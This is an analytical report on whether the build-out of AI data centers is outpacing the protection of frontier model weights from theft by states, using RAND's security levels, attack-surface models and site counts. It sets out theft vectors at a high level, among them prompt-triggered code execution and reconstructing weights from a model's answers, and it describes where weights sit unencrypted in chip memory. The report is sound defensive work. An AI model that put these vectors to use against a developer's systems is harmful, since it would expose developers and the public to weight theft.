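# Whether the AI compute build-out is outpacing the protection of model weights

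## Model weights, security levels and the argument to be tested

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Whoever holds the finished file can run the model without its developer. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are placing these files in more and larger data centers. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, AI developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data center investment by early 2026. Frontier developers are also spending more on security, but some security researchers argue that protection is falling behind the build-out, above all against theft by governments with capable intelligence services.

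### What a thief would get

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organization RAND, gives the standard account of why weights need special protection. Weights embody the expensive parts of a model, which are the computing power, data and refinements in method that went into training it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A rival would have to pay those costs again to reproduce such a model, but a thief needs only enough chips to run it and its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights file. The developer can't monitor how a stolen copy is used, and no one can recall it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly,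 and cited leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Weight files are large, which helps the defender. Developers who keep their weights private seldom publish the file size, but Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that releases its weights openly, offers a recent comparison. Its *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the download takes up 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight the file would be 5.6 terabytes, but a thief would not need that precision, since RAND observed that versions reduced to four bits still perform decently.

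As the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation. A terabyte is also harder than a document to move out of a building unnoticed, and how much harder depends on the connection. A link carrying 10 gigabits per second would transfer Kimi K3's weights in about 21 minutes, while a hidden transfer at 100 kilobytes per second would take six months.

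### Why encryption does not settle the matter

A developer can encrypt model weights in storage and in transit over a network, but neither measure protects them while they are in use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, draws this distinction.

The gap exists because a chip needs the actual values of the weights to run a model. To answer a request, it turns the request into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. Methods exist for calculating directly on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for models of this size. So a server fetches the encrypted file, decrypts it into its main memory and copies the decrypted weights over an internal connection into the fast memory mounted beside the AI chip's processors. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the weights stay in that memory for as long as the service runs, and the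 chip reads them again on every pass. Encrypting the chip's memory as well would slow every read, by an amount the paper calls prohibitive.

Weights in this condition are a live copy, usable by anyone who can read the memory. A thief who steals an encrypted copy from a disk also needs the key. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists several possible readers on an ordinary server: the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers), the host's operating system, another customer on the same machine, and a person with physical access.

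Chip makers have a partial answer in confidential computing, hardware features that keep data encrypted and isolated from the machine's own operator while it is processed. Accounts differ on how well it protects the weights. The benchmarking paper describes them as encrypted throughout, including in the chip's memory. Jain and colleagues describe that memory as holding readable weights behind an access control, so someone who probes the hardware directly could still recover them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, supports the second description. It calls for tamper protection around chip memory because data sits there unencrypted during computation, and it notes that the commercial products exclude physical attacks from the threats they address. On this better-supported reading, confidential computing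 reduces the number of people who can reach a live copy of the weights, but a readable copy remains in memory.

### Training, inference and who controls the machines

Developers create live copies of the weights mainly for training, which makes the model, and inference, which runs the trained model to answer requests. According to Jain and colleagues, the weights change constantly during training, and the developer keeps them in a few tightly managed clusters of similar machines. For inference, the developer freezes one version and keeps duplicates in memory on rented chips in many places, where an attacker can watch the same data repeatedly and piece partial captures together. Jain and colleagues chose to study inference for this reason. They did not measure the difference, though the mechanism is clear. RAND divides the uses of weights more finely into training, research on trained models,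 the developer's internal use, public service over the internet, and copies that customers run on their own premises.

In many of these settings the developer does not own the machines. A compute provider owns them or runs the building that houses them. The provider may be a large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, a specialist AI cloud, or a data center landlord. Typically the developer controls the software on its rented machines, while the provider controls the hardware and employs or hires the people who can touch it. Jain and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies that give up physical control in this way.

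A site is one physical data center campus. One provider may run dozens of sites, one site may house several providers' machines, and a popular model may have hundreds of live copies in a single building. A count of sites, providers or copies is therefore a poor guide to the other two.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

The protection model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND sorted attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). It drew on interviews with 32 experts and a catalog of 38 ways to steal weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted both sets of definitions and extended the scale to cover trade secrets about how to build models.

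| Attacker class | Resources assumed for one operation | Examples | What the matching level claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers in search of easy targets | SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic efforts |
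| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
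| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

"State resources" include legal cover and the ability to intercept communications networks. These are things that money alone does not buy a criminal group.

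The same government can appear in both of the last two rows, depending on how badly it wants the target. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. State-resistant security, meaning protection likely to stop a capable state's operation aimed at the developer, therefore ranges from SL4 to SL5. SL4 is adequate if the weights are one of a hundred targets, but SL5 is necessary if they are among the state's top priorities. Thiergart and colleagues plan for the second case, and their main example is a developer close to automating AI research, whose models other governments would have strong reasons to steal.

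RAND's claims also weaken at higher security levels. RAND wrote that an SL3 system "can likely" stop its attackers and that an SL4 system can likely stop "most" standard operations, but only that someone could plausibly claim this kind of protection for an SL5 system.

Behind each level stands a list of measures, and each list includes everything on the lists below it. Three items show how steeply the demands rise:

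- At SL3 a developer keeps weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, lets staff work with them only through interfaces that make copying hard, and maintains two independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.
- At SL4 the weights sit in setups physically separate from the outside world. Confidential computing protects them in use, four independent layers replace two, and hardware caps the data that can leave, a measure known as an egress limit. RAND's example was a cap of 5 percent of the weights' size per year, which for a file as big as Kimi K3 means 78 gigabytes.
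- At SL5 the developer either cuts the network off entirely or locks the weights inside tamperproof devices that can run the model but cannot output it. It also needs eight independent layers.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

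On RAND's scale, strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. RAND pointed out that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy even if the rest of the company is well defended, so a developer's level can be no higher than that of its worst-protected usable copy. The upper levels rest on expert judgment. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND described its lists as a rough calibration and said they were not meant as a compliance standard.

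### The argument in four steps

Others have already published versions of the argument about growth. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) begin with shared data centers, where an American company may rent racks beside a Chinese one and short-term local contractors routinely swap servers. They add that the January 2025 American rules on where companies may keep weights are now effectively dead. IAPS focuses more on pace and cost, arguing that operators are building at an unprecedented rate, that many of the new data centers will be outside the West, and that security is cheaper and simpler to design in than to add afterwards. It also expects private firms to underinvest in security because much of the damage from a theft would fall on others.

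Joined together and stripped of detail, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The places that hold live copies of frontier models' weights are multiplying.
2. Each added place gives a state more ways to reach the weights.
3. Protection spreads to new places more slowly than the places open.
4. Developers therefore stay where they are, or fall further from state-resistant security, even as they spend more.

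Each step can fail separately. Step 1 could be false even during a building boom if developers kept their most capable models at a few sites and used the rest for smaller models or other work. Step 2 depends on how a state would get in. If its easiest route is a flaw in software that every site runs, or an engineer whose account reaches all of them, one more building may add almost no risk. Step 3 would fail if developers could design a protection once and install it everywhere, or if new data centers opened with better defenses than existing ones.

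Step 4 does not follow from the other three steps alone. New places might add risk while better defenses at the existing places removed more, so the developer's total risk would fall. "Stay where they are" and "fall further" are also different outcomes, and a company could remain at SL3 for years while becoming a steadily harder target. The conclusion could even be true for a reason unrelated to growth, because SL4 and SL5 might be out of a commercial developer's reach however many sites it has.

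## What an attack surface is, and when another copy adds to it

Step 2 of the argument holds that each added place gives a state more ways to reach the weights. How true that is depends on what counts as a way. Security specialists discuss this as the "attack surface", but most use the term loosely. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that used the term and found that 71 percent neither defined it nor cited a definition.

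### What belongs to an attack surface

In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For model weights, these points include the data center's doors and servers, the staff login page, updates the developer installs from its software suppliers, the public service that answers customers' requests, and any employee an attacker could bribe.

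A point belongs to the attack surface whether or not anyone has found a flaw there. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its known bugs. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) later defined the idea mathematically for software. In that model, a program's surface consists of the functions that take data in or send it out, the channels that lead to those functions, and the stored files that both the program and an attacker can access. Program A has a larger surface than a similar program B if A's surface includes everything in B's and at least one thing more. Manadhata and Wing proved that A is then open to every attack possible on B, plus others.

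The same logic fits data centers. If a developer opens a site and changes nothing else, attackers keep all their old routes and gain new ones, so step 2 is true almost by definition. But if the developer also closes off routes elsewhere, the new surface does not contain the old one, and the theorem no longer applies.

A longer list of routes also gives little indication of how useful the new ones are. Manadhata and Wing weighted each item by the harm an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort of gaining access to it, then added up the weights. They noted that a system with 1,000 entry points weighted 1 each scores worse than a system with a single entry point weighted 999, although most people would call the first safer. They therefore compared only similar systems, such as two versions of one program. A bare count of data centers has the same problem when some operators guard their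 buildings much better than others.

Attack surface is also distinct from the number of sites, the value of the target and the strength of the attacker. One site has many entry points, and some entry points, such as a staff login, may not belong to any site. A more valuable model attracts a larger operation but doesn't add entry points. Manadhata and Wing deliberately defined the surface without reference to an attacker's skill or resources, which determine how many of the entry points the attacker can use. RAND's experts rated eight of its 38 attack vectors (ways to steal weights) as probably feasible only for attackers at OC4 or OC5.

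Against a patient attacker, the size of the attack surface may matter more than any particular flaw in it. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that in such a case "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and finding a bug there is a detail. Reducing the attack surface is the main theme of RAND's SL3.

### Shared and site-specific weaknesses

A shared weakness, such as a bug in software that every site runs, exposes all the sites, while a site-specific weakness, such as a technician who takes bribes, exposes only one. Opening another site adds site-specific weaknesses, but it adds shared ones only if it brings in new software, new suppliers or new people with wide access.

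RAND did not sort its vectors this way, but it made a similar distinction between flaws in one target's setup and flaws in products that nearly everyone uses. Flaws in common products are harder to find, but states look for them anyway because they can reuse them in many operations with little extra effort. RAND's catalog describes the vectors in enough detail to sort them all, though some placements are judgment calls.

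| Category and number of vectors | Usually shared | Usually site-specific | Depends on the reach of the person, account or supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Newly found flaws; bulk access to undisclosed flaws; known flaws without a full fix | None | Flaws with a fix that someone has not installed |
| Compromising credentials (4) | None | None | Tricking staff; guessing passwords; finding exposed ones; widening access already gained |
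| Undermining access control (4) | Broken encryption; deliberate backdoors; bugs in login systems; stolen master keys | None | None |
| Bypassing the main defenses (3) | None | None | Wrong settings; less secure extra copies; less secure ways to log in |
| Attacks specific to AI (5) | Flaws in AI software; sabotage of its supply chain; prompts that trigger code; working out the weights from answers; training an imitation on answers | None | None |
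| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | None | Reaching networks cut off from the internet; reading signals that equipment gives off; wiretaps | None |
| Unauthorized physical access (7) | None | Entering the server room; planting USB devices; defeating locks and cameras; opening protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover | Getting at staff devices elsewhere |
| Supply chain (3) | Outside code built into the developer's own | None | Services and equipment; vendors with access to information |
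| Human intelligence (5) | None | None | Bribes; extortion; planted job candidates; leverage over the company; access that its leaders approve |
| Total (38) | 13 | 9 | 16 |

The totals do not measure risk, since one vector can matter more than ten others. The cases behind them show how the two kinds of weakness differ. In a 2023 attack on Microsoft's Outlook email service, hackers obtained one cryptographic key, forged login tokens with it and entered the accounts of dozens of organizations, regardless of where the servers were. By contrast, the thieves who overpowered a guard at a Chicago data center in 2007, in the fourth break-in there in two years, got the equipment in that building.

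The last column is the longest, and much of it depends on the developer's own choices. If one engineer's account opens every site, that account is a weakness all the sites share. The developer can limit each account to one site, as security teams often do to contain a break-in. But containment works best when each site holds different data, and here every site holds the same weights, so a thief needs to break into only one.

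### A simple model of the total risk

The developer keeps its weights safe only if the shared defenses hold and every site holds as well. Take one attacker and one period, such as a year. Let *s* be the chance of a theft through shared weaknesses, *q* the chance of a theft through the site-specific weaknesses of any one site, and *n* the number of sites with a live copy. If all these events are independent, the chances that each defense holds can simply be multiplied together:

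chance of theft = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose *s* is 5 percent and *q* is 1 percent, which are illustrative values and do not describe any real developer. With three sites, the shared defenses hold 95 percent of the time and all three sites hold 97 percent of the time. Both hold about 92 percent of the time, so the chance of theft is about 8 percent. The table repeats the calculation for more sites and for sites that are twice as safe.

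| Sites with a live copy | Chance of theft, *q* = 1% | Chance of theft, *q* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 6% |
| 30 | 30% | 18% |
| 100 | 65% | 42% |

If a developer halves *q*, the risk at each site, while growing from 30 sites to 100, its total risk still rises from 30 percent to 42 percent. To stay at 30 percent, it would have to cut *q* to 0.3 percent. While *q* is small, the sites' share of the risk stays the same only if *q* falls about as fast as *n* grows.

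Each site's 1 percent is the product of the chances of success at several steps. For example, an attacker might have a 20 percent chance of getting someone into the server room, then a 25 percent chance of reading the weights from a machine, then a 20 percent chance of getting the file out. A measure such as an egress limit therefore lowers *q* at every site where it makes one of these steps harder.

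RAND's feasibility scores cannot supply the missing values, because they run from 1 to 5 and an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when further steps remain. The scores also assume a typical technology company with SL1 defenses. The experts largely agreed about most digital attacks, which make up much of *s*. Their views varied widely on physical, supply chain and human attacks, which make up most of *q*, and they disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers. The risk that one more building adds when the attacker is a state is therefore among the least certain quantities in the argument.

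### Where the assumptions fail

Real sites are not independent. Many have the same operator, building design or guard company, so a fault at one is likely to exist at others. For a given average *q*, this lowers the total chance of theft. Suppose one contractor guards all 100 sites and is equally likely to be excellent, with no risk at any site, or poor, with a 2 percent risk at each. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of theft is 46 percent instead of 65. If either all the sites were breached or none were, 100 of them would be as risky as one, and the total would be 6 percent.

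All the sites in a country are also effectively one site to a government that can take them by force. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, for example, the military sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country.

The formula also assumes that the attacker tries every site. An attacker with time for only one serious attempt would study the sites and choose the weakest, so the worst *q* matters more than the number of sites. Adding sites still raises the risk, because a larger group is more likely to include a badly run one. Suppose 1 site in 20 is badly run and has a *q* of 10 percent, while the rest have a *q* of 0.5 percent. The chance of at least one bad site is 14 percent among 3 sites, 79 percent among 30 and 99 percent among 100. An attacker who can identify the worst site and tries only that one succeeds about 2, 8 and 10 percent of the time, respectively.

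In this version, going from 3 sites to 30 quadruples the risk from site-specific weaknesses, but going from 30 to 100 barely changes it, because with 30 sites the attacker almost certainly already has a bad one to target. Extra guards at the good sites don't help until someone fixes the bad one.

With shared weaknesses included, the chance of theft across the 100 sites is about 14 percent if the attacker gets one try at the worst site and 64 percent if it can try them all. A state is probably somewhere between these two cases. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts, and that states that have already built their tools can run another operation at little extra cost. But a failed attempt may alert the developer, which can then tighten security at the remaining sites.

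Finally, new sites add little risk if the shared weaknesses are bad enough. With *s* at 5 percent, growing from 3 sites to 30 adds 22 percentage points to the chance of theft. With *s* at 90 percent, it adds only 2, because the attacker would probably have succeeded anyway. A top intelligence service may be such an attacker. RAND observes that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) is very different from defending against one with two, since many layers of software defense can fail together.

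The number of sites therefore matters more as a developer gets better at closing shared weaknesses. Suppose a developer has reduced *s* to 5 percent and wants a total risk below 10 percent. With 3 sites, each site's own risk can be at most about 1.8 percent. With 100 sites, the limit is about 0.05 percent. Adding buildings can make a company approaching SL4 or SL5 much less secure, but it makes little difference to a company whose company-wide security is poor.

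### Four hard cases

A second rack of servers in a hall that already holds a live copy adds points to the attack surface, because someone could tamper with the new machines too. But the same doors, guards and staff protect both racks, so almost anyone who can reach the second could already reach the first, and *q* hardly changes. It would change if the new rack stood outside a locked cage, or if other customers used the same machines, which RAND's SL3 list forbids. More machines also mean more maintenance visits and more discarded parts, and RAND names both as ways for attackers to get in.

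If the key to an encrypted backup is never brought into the building, the backup helps only an attacker who gets the key some other way, and that attacker would probably have other copies to open. The bigger danger is that staff neglect the backup's security. RAND lists less secure extra copies as a separate attack vector and cites Uber, where attackers found database backups in a poorly protected environment. If staff ever decrypt the backup in the building to use it, it also becomes a live copy, and someone who had reached the machine earlier could have left a device or program to capture the key. This is why RAND says that encryption alone does not stop an attacker with physical access.

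Copies of an obsolete model add little to the attack surface, because a thief would gain little by stealing one. Once a developer has published a model's weights, RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies. An old model can still matter because of where it runs. Hackers who attacked the Sands casino company began with a weakly protected test server, took a senior engineer's login from it and used that to get into the rest of the network. Machines that run an old model are part of the newest model's attack surface if they accept the same logins as the machines that run the newest one.

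The hardest comparison is between one new operator and ten new halls run by an existing one. A new compute provider brings its own administrators, management software and subcontractors, and a flaw in any of these can expose every site it runs. This is why the claim that a developer is only as secure as its compute providers is partly true. The formula can include this risk with an extra factor (1 − *r*) for each provider, where *r* is the chance of theft through a provider-wide weakness. If *r* is 3 percent and *q* is 1 percent, again as illustrations, a new provider with a single site adds a risk of about 4 percent. Ten halls on campuses that already hold the weights might add 0.1 percent each, or 1 percent together. Ten halls on ten new campuses, each with its own gates and technicians, add almost 10 percent. On these figures, the new operator adds more risk than the ten halls only if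 the halls are on existing campuses.

### Which growth matters most

Growth is most dangerous when it gives new people and systems access to a live copy of a developer's most valuable model. A first site with a new provider adds both the provider's company-wide weaknesses and the building's own. A new campus run by an existing provider adds only the building's weaknesses, but these add up across many campuses. A site that is clearly less secure than the rest is especially concerning, because an attacker who can make only one attempt will target it. More chips in a hall that already holds the weights, encrypted copies whose keys stay elsewhere, and old models on separate networks matter much less.

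Spending, chip counts and electricity use are therefore poor measures of attack surface. A developer could add little attack surface by tripling its computing power on three campuses, but a great deal by spreading the same chips over thirty sites run by six companies. RAND's SL3 list calls for no more than 20 people to be able to copy the full weights, and for several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, to approve each copy that goes to a new data center.

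## How far sites, operators and countries have multiplied

Step 1 of the argument is that live copies of frontier models' weights are kept in a growing number of places. Outsiders can't count those places directly, but they can count data centers, estimate how much electricity each one draws, and follow developers' contracts with the companies that run them. That evidence covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until SpaceX bought it.

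The most detailed public list of data centers comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures size by IT power, the maximum power the computing equipment can draw. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent. Epoch counts neighboring buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are within 10 kilometers of each other, so each data center on its list roughly corresponds to a site.

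### The main sites in late 2026

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's list included 99 data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts (GW). Most of the current figures in the table below come from that list, and most of the planned figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Site | Used by | Owner or operator | Chips | Power (GW) | Status |
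|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, with part rented out | SpaceX | Nvidia | 1.25 now, 1.53 planned for 2027 | Operating, expanding |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | Amazon | Amazon's Trainium | 1.04 now, 1.93 planned for 2028 | Operating, expanding |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | Oracle | Nvidia | 0.82 now | Operating |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | Mainly Nvidia | 0.68 now | Operating |
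| Columbus, Ohio (several campuses) | Google | Google | Google's TPUs | About 0.5 for AI | Operating |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Anthropic | SpaceX | Nvidia | About 0.35 now | Operating |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | Oracle | Not announced | 1.75 planned for 2028 | Under construction |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | Not announced | 1.63 planned for 2028 | Under construction |
| Stargate Frontier, Texas | OpenAI | Vantage | Not announced | Permit for 2.6 of gas engines | Under construction |
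| SB Energy campus | OpenAI | SB Energy | Not announced | 10 planned | Announced |
| Monarch Compute Campus | Anthropic | Nscale | Not announced | 0.46 planned | Announced |

These figures are estimates, and Epoch expects about 80 percent of its IT power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They also go out of date quickly. Epoch put Colossus 2 at 0.95 GW in early November and at 1.25 GW later that month. The Colossus 1 figure is based on its roughly 230,000 chips and Epoch's estimate of the power each needs.

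OpenAI rents nearly all its computing power, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Its newer campuses involve more companies. Vantage, a data center landlord, is building Stargate Frontier. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reported that VoltaGrid holds the permit for the power plant. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a planned 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus would have more than five times the power of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

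Anthropic also rents, but from a longer list of companies. In 2025 its main suppliers were Amazon and Google. *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* (The Information, September 2026) tallied at least 14.8 GW in deals signed since the previous October, and *The Pre-IPO Arms Race* (Long Yue, 2026) relayed the tally by supplier for Chinese readers. The deals were with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, the cloud companies Lambda and Nscale, the startup Fluidstack, which is building data centers with Anthropic in Texas and New York, and TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner that is developing a 0.4 GW site in Kentucky. CoreWeave, which Epoch lists as a supplier from 2026, brings the total to nine operators, at least six of which appear to be supplying Anthropic already.

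Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two original partners, still account for 11 of the 14.8 GW, so its dependence on them has fallen much less than one would expect from a count of nine. But a small operator can matter as much as a large one for the safety of the weights.

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the SpaceX deals had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, from up to $45 billion in May. Anthropic also disclosed that it runs its models on four families of chips (Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia and AMD) and has written software that assigns jobs to chips and cloud providers. It has begun leasing data centers under a program called Anthropic Direct, partly to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its competitors. Partner companies will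 find the land and power and manage the buildings, so the program is likely to add operators.

Google and Meta are harder to study because they mostly use their own buildings, and their AI laboratories share chips with the rest of the company. Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used between a third and two-thirds of Google's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. *Data Centers 2026*, a survey of the largest campuses by the newsletter Data Center Richness, describes clusters of Google's own sites around Omaha and Columbus that each include several campuses and mix AI with ordinary cloud work. The Columbus figure in the table is an estimate by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm.

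Even these two companies have started to rent. Meta signed with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius in 2025, and Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX beginning in October 2026. SpaceX used to build for its own laboratory but now rents to its rivals. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 in May 2026, and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, also has a contract.

### Countries

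All the operating sites in the table are in the United States. Most of the 99 sites on Epoch's list are too, including 15 in Texas, even though Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to keep its coverage balanced. The foreign sites on the list include two in Malaysia run by the company DayOne.

Plans extend to more countries. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a study of the electricity behind Anthropic's contracts, found commitments to renewable power in Norway and Canada. It linked the Norwegian commitment to a data center lease and the Canadian one to a planned campus in Nova Scotia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes agreements President Trump announced in May 2025 for frontier data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which it says may not be carried out in full.

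Brookings also notes that companies already run AI services from data centers abroad because a model answers faster when it is near its users. These data centers can be far smaller than any on Epoch's list, so copies of a popular model could be running in many more countries than the very few that host the largest sites.

### Growth since 2023

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total power over several years. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Its chips also improved, so its computing power grew faster than its electricity.

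Epoch compares all five by converting each developer's chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that could do the same number of calculations. The table gives Epoch's middle estimates in millions.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth | Outside operators used or signed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 4.5 times | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Vantage, SB Energy |
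| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 3.8 times | SpaceX (a contract with Google as a whole) |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 5.7 times | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale, Fluidstack, TeraWulf |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.0 times | CoreWeave, Google, Oracle, Nebius |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 3.1 times | Oracle |

The combined total for the five slightly more than quadrupled in a year, from about 1.5 million to about 6.1 million. Some of the figures are very uncertain. For example, Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

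The figure for Anthropic depends heavily on a claim by its rival OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch widened its error range because of this discrepancy and suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and capacity that arrived late in the year.

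OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion in all of 2025.

### Training, research and inference

A developer can train a model almost anywhere, but it gains from running the model close to customers. A company whose growth comes mostly from inference should therefore end up with more sites than one that grows by training larger models.

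OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D (research and training) in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The R&D share was higher in 2024, when most R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Many experimental models would probably be of limited use to a thief, so much of OpenAI's hardware may hold nothing as valuable as its best model.

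Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Epoch estimates that about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute served customers who reached its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Microsoft, and the machines involved might equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch leaves these machines out of OpenAI's total, although they run OpenAI's models.

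Public estimates of how Google divides its compute conflict. SemiAnalysis put Google DeepMind's training at about 40 percent of all Google's compute, while Google's finance chief has said that about half the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. If both are right, only about 10 percent remains for Google's consumer chatbot, search, advertising and everything else, which is hard to believe. Epoch notes the conflict but does not resolve it. Meta has given no split between training and inference, but Epoch's rough guess is that about half its AI compute goes to systems that recommend posts and advertisements, which do not need frontier weights.

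Industry-wide estimates also disagree, according to Brookings. The International Energy Agency concluded in 2026 that AI's energy use had "shifted decisively from training to inference". The consulting firm McKinsey projected in December 2025 that inference would overtake training in 2027. An August 2025 report by Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute found it unclear which way the balance would shift, since rising demand could also lead developers to train bigger models. The industry figures include many companies that run models without training any, so inference may well make up a smaller share at the five developers. OpenAI moved toward inference from 2024 to 2025, the same direction the energy agency describes.

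### What nobody outside can see

Developers do not publish which sites hold live copies of which model. A list of data centers can therefore mislead in both directions.

Some sites on the list may hold no frontier weights. Epoch cautions that companies can split a data center among several users and run many jobs in it at once. Other sites hold weights but appear on no list. Epoch looks mainly for data centers that will reach about 100 megawatts (MW), or 0.1 gigawatts, and smaller ones are harder to find. In July 2026, the little over 60 sites it was tracking held about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

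The length of the list is also a poor guide to growth, because most of its increase from about 60 sites in July to 99 in late November must come from Epoch AI finding and adding sites. Companies can't have started and finished that many data centers in four months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* found that the largest ones take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW. On November 18, 76 of the list's 96 sites were operating and 20 were under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses Epoch's data.

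A minimum count is still possible for Anthropic, because each operator it uses must have at least one site. At the end of 2025 the company was using New Carlisle, probably a second Amazon campus in Mississippi, and at least one Google site, for a total of three or more. By late 2026 it had added the two Colossus sites and at least one each from Microsoft, CoreWeave and Fluidstack, bringing the total to eight or more. The true numbers are probably higher for both years, and no public information shows whether its most capable model runs at all of the sites.

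### Which kind of growth has been fastest

A developer's total power is the number of its sites multiplied by their average size. OpenAI's power tripled in 2025, but this growth could have come from tripling either the number of sites or their average size.

Larger sites explain much of the growth. At the end of 2024, SpaceXAI's main site, Colossus 1, had about 0.24 GW running. Less than two years later, Colossus 2 has 1.25 GW, about five times as much. OpenAI's Abilene site draws more power than the company's entire fleet did at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, about three times as many as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

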